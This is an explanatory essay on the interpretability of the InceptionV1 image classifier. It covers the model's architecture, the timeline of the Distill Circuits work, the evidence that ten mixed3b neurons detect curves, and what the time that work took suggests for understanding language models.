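# How long it took to understand InceptionV1, and what that suggests for language models

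## InceptionV1 and the terms used to describe its insides

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that researchers at Google described in September 2014. Between 2017 and 2021, a small group publishing in Distill, an online machine learning journal, worked out what some of its internal detectors respond to and how the model's weights compute those responses. They left most of the model unexplained. If this partial explanation took about six years, how long after the release of a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, should we expect to understand its insides? And how much of them should we expect to understand?

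The model takes a colour photograph and assigns it to one of 1,000 classes, such as "streetcar" or "Labrador retriever". The classes come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. From 2010, an annual contest called ILSVRC gave every entrant the same 1.2 million or so training photographs from 1,000 of ImageNet's categories and scored all entries on the same unseen test photographs (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Some of the classes are hard to tell apart, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. About a hundred of the classes are dogs, according to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which gives this as the reason the network has many detectors that respond to parts of dogs.

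Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented InceptionV1's design and contest result in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Their team name, GoogLeNet, was a tribute to Yann LeCun's early network LeNet-5, and many papers use it for the model. The model won the 2014 classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, against 7.32% for the runner-up. (Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose correct label is missing from the model's five best guesses.) The network had one-twelfth as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as the 2012 winner. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that one practised human annotator got 5.1% wrong on a sample of 1,500 test photographs, where the model's estimated error was 6.8%. A second annotator, on a smaller sample, got 12.0% wrong. The model therefore came close to human accuracy on this one narrow test. The 2015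 winner, ResNet, reduced the error to 3.57%.

Szegedy and colleagues got the 6.67% error by averaging the outputs of seven trained networks over 144 crops of each photograph. A single network given one crop had an error of 10.07%. The Distill group studied a single network, so 10.07% is probably the better guide to the performance they were trying to explain.

### From pixels to a class

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which applies a set of small filters to the previous layer's output. A filter is a grid of weights that slides across its input. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value underneath it and adds up the products. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) highlights that each output value depends only on a local patch of the input and that the same weights apply at every position.

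A small example shows one such step. Take a scrap of a grey photograph, three pixels high and five wide, with a bright bar (brightness 5) on a dark ground (brightness 0), and a filter of two by two weights:

$$
\text{input}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&5&5&0\\0&0&5&5&0\\0&0&5&5&0\end{bmatrix}
\qquad
\text{filter}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}
$$

In the top left corner the filter covers four zeros, and the sum is 0. One step to the right it covers the left edge of the bar, and the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 5) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 5) = 10. Another step brings it fully inside the bar, where the positive and negative products cancel. At the right edge of the bar the sum is −10. The second row of stops gives the same four numbers:

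$$
\begin{bmatrix}0&10&0&-10\\0&10&0&-10\end{bmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ }\;
\begin{bmatrix}0&10&0&0\\0&10&0&0\end{bmatrix}
$$

The arrow stands for the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After the ReLU, this filter detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right, and does not respond to the opposite edge. Without ReLUs, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything more.

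The output of one filter across all positions is a channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, each a map of where in the picture its pattern occurs and how strongly. The next layer reads all of these at once, so a filter there has a separate grid of weights for every incoming channel. Write $x_c$ for incoming channel $c$, $w_{k,c}$ for the grid of weights that connects it to outgoing channel $k$, and $b_k$ for a constant that training also sets. The value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is then

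$$
a_k(i,j)=\max\Bigl(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Bigr).
$$

When Olah and colleagues speak of reading an algorithm off the weights, they mean the weights in the grids $w_{k,c}$. A positive weight in a grid means that activity in the earlier channel at that relative position raises activity in the later channel, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. In a 1×1 convolution, each grid holds a single weight, so the convolution mixes channels at one position and takes no input from neighbouring positions.

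The first three layers of InceptionV1 are ordinary convolutions, and they are followed by nine Inception modules, which were the new part of the design. Each module passes its input through four parallel branches. One branch is a 1×1 convolution. Two others start with a 1×1 convolution, followed by a 3×3 convolution in one and a 5×5 in the other. The last applies max-pooling, which replaces each 3×3 window with its largest value, and then a 1×1 convolution. The textbook chapter *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains that all four branches pad the edges of the input. The module then stacks their channels into a single output. Szegedy and colleagues wanted each stage to handle patterns of several sizes at once. They put 1×1 convolutions before the larger ones to save computation. In the first module, reducing 192 incoming channels to 16 before the 5×5 convolution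 cuts that branch from about 154,000 weights to about 16,000.

Weights are harder to read in InceptionV1's 3×3 and 5×5 branches. Two convolutions with a ReLU between them separate a neuron in one of these branches from a neuron in the previous layer, so no single grid of weights connects the two neurons. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the product as the connection. They acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU, so their weight diagrams for these branches only approximate what the network computes.

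The names of the layers recur in every study of the model. The tutorial for Lucid, a software library for visualising neural networks, gives them in order, and Szegedy and colleagues give the size of the grid of positions at each stage:

| Layers, from input to output | Type | Grid of positions |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution | 112×112 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 56×56 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56×56 |
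| mixed3a, mixed3b | Inception modules | 28×28 |
| mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c, mixed4d, mixed4e | Inception modules | 14×14 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | Inception modules | 7×7 |

Wherever the grid shrinks from one row to the next, a max-pooling step has halved its height and width, so each position deeper in the network depends on a larger part of the photograph. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over its 7×7 grid. A final linear layer turns these averages into 1,000 scores, one per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The usual description of InceptionV1 as 22 layers deep counts three convolutions, two layers for each of the nine modules, and the final linear layer. During training, Szegedy and colleagues attached two small extra classifiers to mixed4a and mixed4d to strengthen the training signal in the earlier layers, then discarded them afterwards.

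Layers at different depths respond to different things. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares three layers and finds mostly textures and simple patterns in mixed3b, recognisable things that many classes share (eyes, leaves, water) in mixed4c, and combinations close to the final classes in mixed5b. For example, sand and water activate mixed4c in separate ways, and both count towards the class "sandbar". By mixed5b they have merged into one pattern.

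### Neurons, features and circuits

In *Zoom In* and most later work on InceptionV1, a neuron is one channel, meaning a single detector applied at every position of the image. Its activation at a position is the number it outputs there, and it "fires" when that number is well above zero. *Feature Visualization* (2017) instead uses "neuron" for the detector at one particular position and "channel" for the detector as a whole. The choice greatly affects any count of neurons, because each channel of mixed4a has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. Distill counts channels and puts the total for InceptionV1 at around 10,000, which its introduction to the series of articles on the model presents as a number a group of people could work through one by one.

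InceptionV1 was attractive partly because its size was manageable and partly because its neurons looked easy to interpret. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses the network for its demonstrations because the neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and adds that the researchers were still investigating why. This matters when treating InceptionV1 as a precedent, because a network chosen partly for its legibility may well have been quicker to explain than a typical one.

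Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer's shortened name and its number, so neuron 447 of mixed4c is 4c:447. OpenAI, where the *Zoom In* team worked, used this notation when it introduced Microscope, an online collection of neuron visualisations. Its example was 4c:447, which a researcher might describe as a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237).

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the glossary of *Zoom In* it is a function that assigns one number to each input, and in practice it is a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer:

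$$
f(x)=v_1a_1(x)+v_2a_2(x)+\dots+v_na_n(x).
$$

If only one of the weights $v$ is nonzero, the feature is a single neuron, which is the case researchers on InceptionV1 examined most. But a feature can also combine several neurons. *Feature Visualization* describes adding a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, which produces a direction for black-and-white mosaics.

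Taken literally, the glossary's definition counts any direction as a feature, even one picked at random. Olah and colleagues therefore add the term "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property a person can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, even if the response is noisy. The dispute about InceptionV1 is over how many of its features are meaningful in this sense. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions sometimes look interpretable too, though less often than single neurons do. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron is not always the right unit.

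A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, the wheel detector, the window detector, the car detector and the weights from the first two to the third form a small circuit. Olah and colleagues mostly study circuits of fewer than a dozen features, although their definition sets no upper limit. Explaining a circuit requires a stronger claim than describing a neuron. Calling 4c:447 a car detector describes when it fires. Explaining its circuit also means describing how the network computes that response and predicting what will change if someone edits the weights.

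### Feature visualisation and dataset examples

Researchers get most of their first evidence about what a neuron detects from two tools. One is feature visualisation, which generates an image that makes the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. This resembles training, except that the image changes instead of the weights. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, summed over all positions, and $\eta$ is a small step size, each round in the simplest version replaces $x$ with $x+\eta\,\nabla a(x)$.

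Without constraints, this procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but is unrecognisable. *Feature Visualization* surveys ways to prevent this. Some methods penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up. Others use a second, separately trained model to restrict the search to realistic images. A feature visualisation therefore reflects both the neuron and the researcher's settings, and the more a method pushes towards realistic pictures, the harder it becomes to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the method.

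Dataset examples are real images chosen for how strongly they activate a given neuron. The researcher runs many photographs through the network and looks at those with the highest activations, and ideally also at some with middling ones. These examples show how the neuron responds to the kind of picture the network was built for. But things often occur together in photographs, so if a neuron's top twenty images all show dogs on grass, the researcher can't tell from them whether it responds to the dog or to the grass. Feature visualisation can help, because everything in the generated image either raised the activation or was favoured by the method's own constraints.

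*Feature Visualization* uses both generated images and dataset examples to interpret neuron 143 in mixed4a. A plain visualisation showed eyes and downward curves. This image did activate the neuron, but it wrongly suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, adding a term to the optimisation that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all showed fur. The dataset examples broadly agreed, and they included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

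Optimisation and the displayed photographs can both miss something rare that a neuron also responds to. For a few neurons, the Distill group also ran tests with drawn shapes and rotated photographs, and examined the weights.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues set out their programme as three claims about neural networks in general, with InceptionV1 as the main source of examples:

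1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The name for this claim is universality.

"Zoom In" calls its claims about neural networks speculative and deliberately states them strongly. It follows the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, on how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong. The paper offers its claims partly as advice on how to study a network, as well as descriptions of what is inside one.

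The third claim, universality, bears most directly on language models. Olah and colleagues write that work on circuits could continue if universality proved false, but would have to change form. If similar features and circuits recur everywhere, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it from one model to the next. If they do not, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models, study each from scratch, and hope that those models "stop changing every year".

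## When the model was released and when each part was explained

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on InceptionV1 on 17 September 2014, and Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020. The gap of about five and a half years is a somewhat misleading measure of how long the model took to understand, because the *Zoom In* team only began reading the model's weights in 2018, and those weights became public some time after the 2014 paper.

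Lag means the time from a model's release to a stated level of understanding of its insides:

$$
\text{lag}=t_{\text{understood}}-t_{\text{released}}.
$$

InceptionV1 took anywhere from about one year to more than six to understand, depending on how we define its release and what counts as understanding. The release can be the day researchers described the design or the day outsiders could download a trained copy. Understanding can mean having pictures of what the neurons respond to or having an account of how the weights compute those responses.

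### The order of events

The first step toward understanding the model was visualization. In mid-June 2015, nine months after the paper, Google engineers blogged about a tool for seeing what each layer of a network had learned. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code in *DeepDream* (2015) two weeks later, on 1 July. Olah was then an intern at Google.

DeepDream works like feature visualisation, except that it starts from a photograph and strengthens the response of a whole layer. This exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in the picture. Pedersen ran the procedure on a middle layer of InceptionV1 in *TensorFlow Tutorial #14* and got photographs covered in dog faces and fur. We can conclude that the layer contains dog detectors, but we can't tell which neurons they are or how the network builds them.

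In November 2017, *Feature Visualization* compared methods for making legible images of single neurons. Olah began trying to explain neurons from their weights in 2018. By the middle of that year he had noticed that the curve detectors form a family, and had made early prototypes of the experiments that measure how each one responds to curves at different angles. In 2019, months before *Zoom In* came out, he presented its main ideas in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation and AI.

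*Zoom In* opened a series of short articles in Distill called the Circuits thread. The thread eventually had nine articles, published over thirteen months.

| Date | Event | Years since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2014 | Paper on InceptionV1 | 0 |
| 1 July 2015 | DeepDream code | 0.8 |
| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | 3.1 |
| 2018 | Olah starts reading neurons from their weights | 3.3–4.3 |
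| 2019 | VISxAI keynote | 4.3–5.3 |
| 10 March 2020 | *Zoom In* | 5.5 |
| April 2020 | Thread article cataloguing the first five layers | 5.5 |
| June 2020 | Thread article on what the curve detectors respond to | 5.7 |
| December 2020 | Thread article on equivariance | 6.2 |
| January 2021 | Thread article on high-low frequency detectors | 6.4 |
| 30 January 2021 | *Curve Circuits* | 6.4 |
| February 2021 | *Visualizing Weights* | 6.4 |
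| April 2021 | Thread article on how neurons sort themselves into branches | 6.6 |
| April 2021 | Thread article on banded weights in final layers | 6.6 |

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) explained the curve detectors, probably more completely than any other part of the model has been explained. They described how the weights compute the detectors' response, then set the weights of a small network by hand to reproduce it. The next three articles in the thread deal with methods and with general patterns in vision networks, so *Curve Circuits* is a better endpoint than the last article for measuring how long it took to explain some part of InceptionV1 in detail.

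The dates in the table are publication dates, and the team knew some of the results much earlier. Many of the figures in the June 2020 article on curve detectors grew out of prototypes that Olah made in mid-2018. *Curve Circuits* says that much of the original research was done before the team decided to split what began as a single paper on the curve family into three. So part of the lag is time spent writing up and illustrating results the team already had, at least in outline.

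### Which trained network the team studied

The claim that neuron 447 of mixed4c detects cars applies to only one set of trained weights. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run of the same design ends with different weights, and its neuron 447 would probably detect something else. Several trained versions of InceptionV1 existed from the beginning. Szegedy and colleagues averaged seven networks for the 2014 contest. Six had the same design and differed in how training sampled the photographs, while the seventh was deeper and wider.

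The Distill group almost certainly studied a file called inception5h, which Google distributed for use with TensorFlow, its machine learning library. The main evidence is that the layer names match. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, a notebook copied by izgzhen (2018), downloads this file and works on layers named mixed3b, mixed4c and mixed4d, the same names used in the Distill articles. A user who listed the file's contents in 2016 also found three softmax outputs, which fits the 2014 design of one main classifier and two extra ones for training.

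Nobody seems to have documented where these weights came from. In the TensorFlow mailing list thread *Retraining variables from inception5h model* (Vighnesh, 2016), Pete Warden, an engineer on Google's TensorFlow team, wrote that the model "roughly corresponds" to the one in the original paper. Pedersen complains that Google's developers did not record which variant it is. The file could hold one of the six contest networks or the product of a later training run.

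It is at least distinct from the other version then in wide use, which ran on an older library called Caffe. The notebook izgzhen saved has a warning that its results may differ from the Caffe version of DeepDream because the TensorFlow network was "independently trained". A bug report by Segalin (2020), *no model.layers when loaded inceptionv1*, shows that Lucid, the visualisation library the Distill group used, offered both networks under separate names.

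More versions have appeared since. OpenVINO's *googlenet-v1-tf*, a copy packaged for an Intel toolkit, ranks the correct class first for 69.81% of ImageNet test photographs and has 1,001 outputs instead of 1,000. Its users subtract 127.5 from each pixel value and divide the result by 127.5, whereas users of inception5h subtract 117 and don't divide. The version in PyTorch, another machine learning library, has a listed accuracy of 69.778%. Its documentation describes the weights as "ported from the original paper", which can't be literally true because the paper contains no weights. Someone who loads either version and looks up a neuron by its Distill number may well find an unrelated detector.

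Outsiders could download inception5h by 15 June 2016, as Vighnesh's question shows. TensorFlow only became public in November 2015, so a file in its format is unlikely to have circulated much before then. Google researchers had also put a reference trained network for the paper on GitHub by 26 October 2015, but it is unclear whether its weights are the same. The weights were therefore most likely released between one and two years after the paper.

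That gives four possible starting points. The table shows the lag in years from each of them to two of the articles.

| Starting point | To *Zoom In* | To *Curve Circuits* |
|---|---|---|
| Paper (17 September 2014) | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| A trained version on GitHub (by 26 October 2015) | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| The inception5h file (by 15 June 2016) | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Olah's first attempts to read the weights (during 2018) | 1.2–2.2 | 2.1–3.1 |

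The lags in the second and third rows are minimums, because both downloads may have been available earlier than the dates shown. The last row has ranges because Olah and colleagues give only the year. That row measures how long the work took once someone had started it, not a lag after a release, since nothing was released in 2018.

By any of these measures, the network was old when the team explained it. In the June 2016 exchange, Warden was already recommending a newer version of Inception as significantly more accurate. In its 2020 write-up of the curve detectors, the team described the network as "half a decade old". Researchers had practical reasons to keep using it, though. Pedersen preferred it to its successor, Inception v3, because inception5h accepted images of any size and seemed to produce prettier pictures.

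### Waiting time and working time

*Zoom In* came out 5.5 years after the InceptionV1 paper, but the team spent only the last 1.2 to 2.2 of those years trying to explain neurons from their weights. The 3.3 to 4.3 years before that don't tell us much about how hard the network is to understand. If Olah had started in 2022, the lag would have been about four years longer for the same network.

But it would be a mistake to subtract the waiting years entirely, because the team needed tools that did not exist in 2014, and some of the same people spent part of the wait building them.

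The first was a way to make readable images of single neurons. Researchers had generated images by optimisation since at least 2009, but they still needed good ways to suppress the noise. The notebook saved by izgzhen shows two. One runs the optimisation at several sizes, enlarging the image between rounds so that small details grow into larger shapes. The other splits each round of pixel adjustments into bands, from fine detail to coarse, and strengthens the coarse bands so that large shapes develop along with the fine texture. With both methods, ten steps at each size gave a smooth picture, and the whole run took a few seconds on a graphics processor, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to look at thousands of neurons. Lucid, a reusable library that its developers call "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream", later included such methods.

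Weights needed their own methods of display. Only the first layer's weights are easy to look at, because its input has just three channels (red, green and blue) and each filter can be shown as a small colour picture. Deeper layers have far too many channels for that. For example, once the 1×1 convolution in front of it is multiplied out, a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d has a 5×5 grid of weights for each of the previous layer's 512 channels, or 12,800 weights in total. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) recommends non-negative matrix factorisation, which compresses the incoming channels into three groups that can be shown as red, green and blue. The resulting picture quickly shows where in its window the neuron responds to different things, but it merges channels that may have different meanings.

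Such displays only help someone who already knows what the earlier neurons detect. A strong weight from neuron 12 to neuron 85 has no obvious meaning until a researcher knows that neuron 12 responds to, for example, a diagonal line. Researchers therefore needed the pictures before they could read the weights, which at least partly explains the order of events from 2015 to 2018.

The team also had to decide what would count as evidence. Olah and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers had no shared standard for judging one another's results. They took several of their tests from visual neuroscience, including those using drawn shapes and rotated photographs. Other tests, such as editing a circuit's weights to check a prediction, require complete access to the network.

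The work leading to *Zoom In* took about 4.7 years if we count tool-building, starting with DeepDream in July 2015, and about two years if we don't. The shorter figure seems the better guide for a team repeating the work on a similar image classifier, since that team could use the existing tools. The longer one is more relevant where those tools don't transfer.

### Who did the work

*Zoom In* has six authors, all then at OpenAI: Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. According to the paper's contribution statement, Olah made the first attempts to explain neurons from their weights and built several of the tools for doing so. Goh extended this work and described the mechanisms behind several neurons. He also found the first recurring pattern in the circuits, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialised. Cammarata then took over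 the main line of research. He traced larger and deeper circuits, greatly increased the number of neurons with a mechanistic explanation, and studied the curve detectors in detail. Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors. Petrov and Carter built infrastructure with Schubert and Cammarata.

*Curve Circuits* relied on even fewer people. Its six authors include Chelsea Voss in place of Petrov, but Olah and Cammarata did most of the analysis. Olah worked out that the network builds curve detectors from lines and edges, and he made the hand-set network. Cammarata investigated the details and extended the hand-set network for the article. Goh helped discover many of the techniques, Carter helped design the figures, Schubert ran the computing infrastructure, and Voss edited the text.

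Nine people are listed as participants in the whole thread. Its online discussion group had more than 300 members by the time of the curve detector article and more than 600 by the time of *Curve Circuits*. But membership is a poor measure of work done, and the contribution statements credit the research to the authors.

The only overall figure Olah and colleagues give for the labour involved is "thousands of hours" spent studying individual neurons. At about 2,000 hours to a working year, that is very roughly one to five person-years, probably excluding much of the tool-building and writing. The team expected to need a week for the curve family but spent months on it. Even so, the total effort was very small for a model that had won an international contest. A larger group might have finished sooner, or covered more of the network in the same time, but nobody tried this, so we don't know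 how much more people would have sped up the work.

### How the thread ended

The thread stopped in April 2021 with much of its planned work unfinished. Olah and colleagues had promised an in-depth article on the circuit that detects dog heads, in which they would test their account by editing the weights, but it never appeared in the thread. The third planned article on curves, which was to compare curve detectors across models, did not appear there either.

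Distill (2021) announced on 2 July, three months after the last article, that it would pause for a year and perhaps indefinitely. The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, helping authors with diagrams and writing. They had also come to doubt that Distill needed to be a journal, since authors could publish the same kind of article on their own websites. Olah and Cammarata were two of the four people who drafted the announcement.

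The editors allowed existing threads, including Circuits, to continue during the pause, but by then the group had begun to split up. Olah had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, where he began studying the internals of language models. Lucid's maintainers archived its code in April 2024, so people can still read it but nobody updates it.

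## Ten curve-detecting neurons: what they respond to

The Distill group tested ten neurons in mixed3b more thoroughly than any others in InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges in one range of orientations, and together they cover nearly the whole circle, spaced 36 degrees apart on average. According to Olah and colleagues, the curves have a radius of around 60 pixels, roughly a quarter of the width of the network's 224-pixel input image. The team's June 2020 article describes what these neurons respond to, and *Curve Circuits* covers how the weights produce that response.

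The team picked curves because researchers disagreed about what vision networks contain. Most accepted that the first layer has edge detectors, but many doubted reports of ear, face or car detectors in later layers. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, so a sceptic might be willing to consider evidence of curve detectors. Curves are also easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments, but conventional computer vision software has difficulty finding them in natural photographs. InceptionV1's training scores only its choice of class, not whether it finds curves.

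People can mean several things when they call a neuron a curve detector. The team made four separate claims:

- Causality: curves themselves make the neuron fire, as opposed to something that often appears alongside curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and regardless of brightness, colour or texture.
- Purity: the neuron has no meaningful second function.
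- Family: together, the neurons cover all orientations.

Purity is the hardest of these to establish. A few strong responses to curves are enough to show that curves excite a neuron, but ruling out a second function requires explaining all its other responses, most of which are weak and hard to interpret.

### Generated images and photographs

Feature visualisation produced a curve every time the team ran it on these neurons, even when they added a term that favours differences between the images. With a polysemantic neuron, that term often reveals the unrelated things the neuron responds to. The curves had contrasting colours on their two sides and rows of short perpendicular lines, which the team called combing.

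The team counted these images as evidence of causality because the procedure builds up whatever raises the neuron's activation. But a generated image shows only what excites the neuron most, and the neuron might respond weakly to both messy curves and something else entirely. So the team looked at how one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, responds to photographs from ImageNet. They studied only one because some of the experiments took a lot of manual work, but they expected the results to apply to the other nine.

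Neuron 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, or at about 86 of the 784 positions where the network applies it to a typical photograph. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200. The frequency of positive activations falls roughly exponentially with their strength.

The team then sampled image patches from every part of this range. The patches that excited the neuron most contained curves like the one in the feature visualisation. Those that excited it weakly contained imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly misaligned. Near zero, most patches had straight lines or no arcs, and a few had curves about 45 degrees from the neuron's best orientation. Curves rotated further than that produced the most negative values. So the response seems to fall steadily as the match gets worse, as we'd expect from a curve detector.

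Many of the patches of photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, so someone looking only at those could conclude that it detects clocks. The team used attribution to check which part of a patch was responsible. Attribution splits a neuron's value into the products of weight and activation that add up to it, and the largest products show which earlier neurons, at which positions, contributed most to the response. The team turned each list of products into a picture by running feature visualisation on the whole set at once. For clocks and other objects, the pictures showed the curved outline.

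Attribution here only approximates the sum, because it relies on the team's multiplied-out weights, which ignore a ReLU. The pictures are probably still a reasonable guide to what excited the neuron.

### Hand labels and the problem of weak firings

For a more direct test, Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated 3b:379. In a random sample, nearly all the patches would have activated the neuron weakly or not at all, so he divided the activations into bins 100 units wide and took the same number of patches from each. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and opposing curve (a curve more than 45 degrees from the neuron's orientation).

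The labels matched the activations well. Patches labelled as curves mostly produced high activations, imperfect curves produced lower ones, and patches with the other two labels produced the lowest. So when 3b:379 fires strongly, the patch almost certainly contains a curve in the orientation it detects.

However, the neuron rarely fires strongly. When the team rescaled the labels to match how often each activation level occurs, strong firings became too rare to see on the chart. Most firings were weak, and most of the weak ones came from patches that Cammarata had not labelled as clear curves. The chart also seemed to show that most curves in the dataset excite the neuron weakly or not at all.

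The second of these results may be largely due to labelling errors. Suppose a neuron is silent on 890 patches out of 1,000 and fires strongly on five, all of them curves. If the person labelling the patches mistakes 2% of the silent ones for curves, the neuron will seem to have missed about 18 curves and found only five. For this reason, the team chose not to publish the usual measures of a detector's accuracy.

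They used contribution to expected value instead. This measure weights each firing by its strength, on the assumption that a strong firing affects later layers more than a weak one. For each bin $b$, let $a_b$ be the typical activation, $p_b$ the share of all cases that fall in the bin, and $q_b$ the fraction of its patches that show a curve or imperfect curve. The share of the neuron's total output that comes from curves is then

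$$
\text{share}=\frac{\sum_b a_b\,p_b\,q_b}{\sum_b a_b\,p_b}.
$$

Here is how it works for an imaginary neuron shown 1,000 patches:

| Activation | Patches | Of which curves or imperfect curves | Total activation | Activation from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | any number | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 90 | 12 | 4,500 | 600 |
| 200 | 15 | 12 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| All firings | 110 | 29 | 10,000 | 5,500 |

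Curves cause only 29 of the 110 firings (26%), but they cause most of the strong ones, so they account for 5,500 of the 10,000 units of activation (55%). Patches where the neuron doesn't fire don't count towards either percentage, so mislabelling them doesn't affect the result.

For the real neuron, too, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the expected value. The weighting makes a large difference because the distribution is roughly exponential. In an exponential distribution, 63% of firings are weaker than average, but they supply only 26% of the total activation.

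The other 45% comes from patches that Cammarata labelled as unrelated or opposing. The team put this down to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Attribution pictures revealed subtle curves in many of the patches, which gave this explanation some support. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. The team suggested that in such cases the neuron might detect curves better than a person does.

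This may well be right, but the argument is partly circular. An attribution picture shows a patch in terms of the earlier neurons that feed the curve detector, and many of those detect lines and smaller curves, so almost anything that excites 3b:379 might look somewhat curved in one. It would be a better test to have several people who didn't know the hypothesis label the same patches. Without that, we can't tell how much of the 45% comes from faint curves, how much is noise, and how much might be a second function. Olah and colleagues concede that their evidence doesn't rule out other stimuli that are rare or excite the neuron only weakly.

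Expected value is also only a rough guide to what matters in the network. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each window, so strong activations may matter more than their share of expected value suggests, which would favour the team's reading. But weak activations in many neurons could add up to something a later layer uses, and expected value can't show this because it is calculated for one neuron at a time.

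### Rotated photographs and drawn shapes

To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the team rotated photographs that strongly excite one of them. As the angle changed, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. Each neuron's response, plotted against the angle, forms a single, roughly bell-shaped bump. The bumps are spread around the full circle but leave two large gaps, partly because other neurons in the layer, known as double curve detectors, respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined this part of the network with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to separate features that are mixed across neurons.

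Photographs aren't labelled with the curvature of what they show, so the team also drew their own curves. They varied the orientation and curvature in small steps and recorded the neuron's response to each. Some simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on the dataset. These drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in the feature visualisation, which the team had produced by a completely different method.

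The drawings are the best evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general. The neurons responded to curves over a wide range of radii, and the shape's fill and colour made little difference. They responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter. This makes sense because a tighter curve of the same length turns through more directions, and a full circle contains all of them. The neurons also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. The team saw this as a natural limit of curve detection, since a straight edge can be thought of as a curve of infinite radius.

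But a partial response to straight edges could also mean that the neurons respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. The team couldn't draw every shape, so they used angles as a control. An angle excited a neuron somewhat when either side lined up with the neuron's preferred curve, and most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The team then rounded off the corner in stages. Each rounder version produced a stronger peak response, so the neurons respond to curvature as well as edge direction.

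In the same experiments, tiny changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawing sometimes changed a neuron's activation dramatically. Some pairs of drawings that a person could barely tell apart produced activations that differed by several standard deviations. The team varied only these two properties, and an image can vary in far more ways, so they suspected that worse cases exist. Edge detectors as early as conv2d1 have the same problem. "Detects curves" therefore describes the general trend in a neuron's response well, but it is a poor guide to the exact activation on a particular image.

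Combing also remains unexplained, and the team did not favour any one explanation. It may be useful because many real curves have lines running across them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. It may help the network detect fur, or sharpen the contrast between a curve and its surroundings. It could also be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors.

Neighbouring layers also have curve detectors, but they are less selective or less clearly about curves. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which those in mixed3b don't. In mixed4a, neuron 4a:406 responds to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. Photographs suggest this is because it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The team preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions rather than a curve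 detector, but admitted that the choice was partly subjective.

### Independent tests of feature visualisation

Other researchers have tested how much people can learn about a neuron from feature visualisation. Several of these experiments used InceptionV1 and the method from *Feature Visualization*, so they are directly relevant to the Distill group's evidence.

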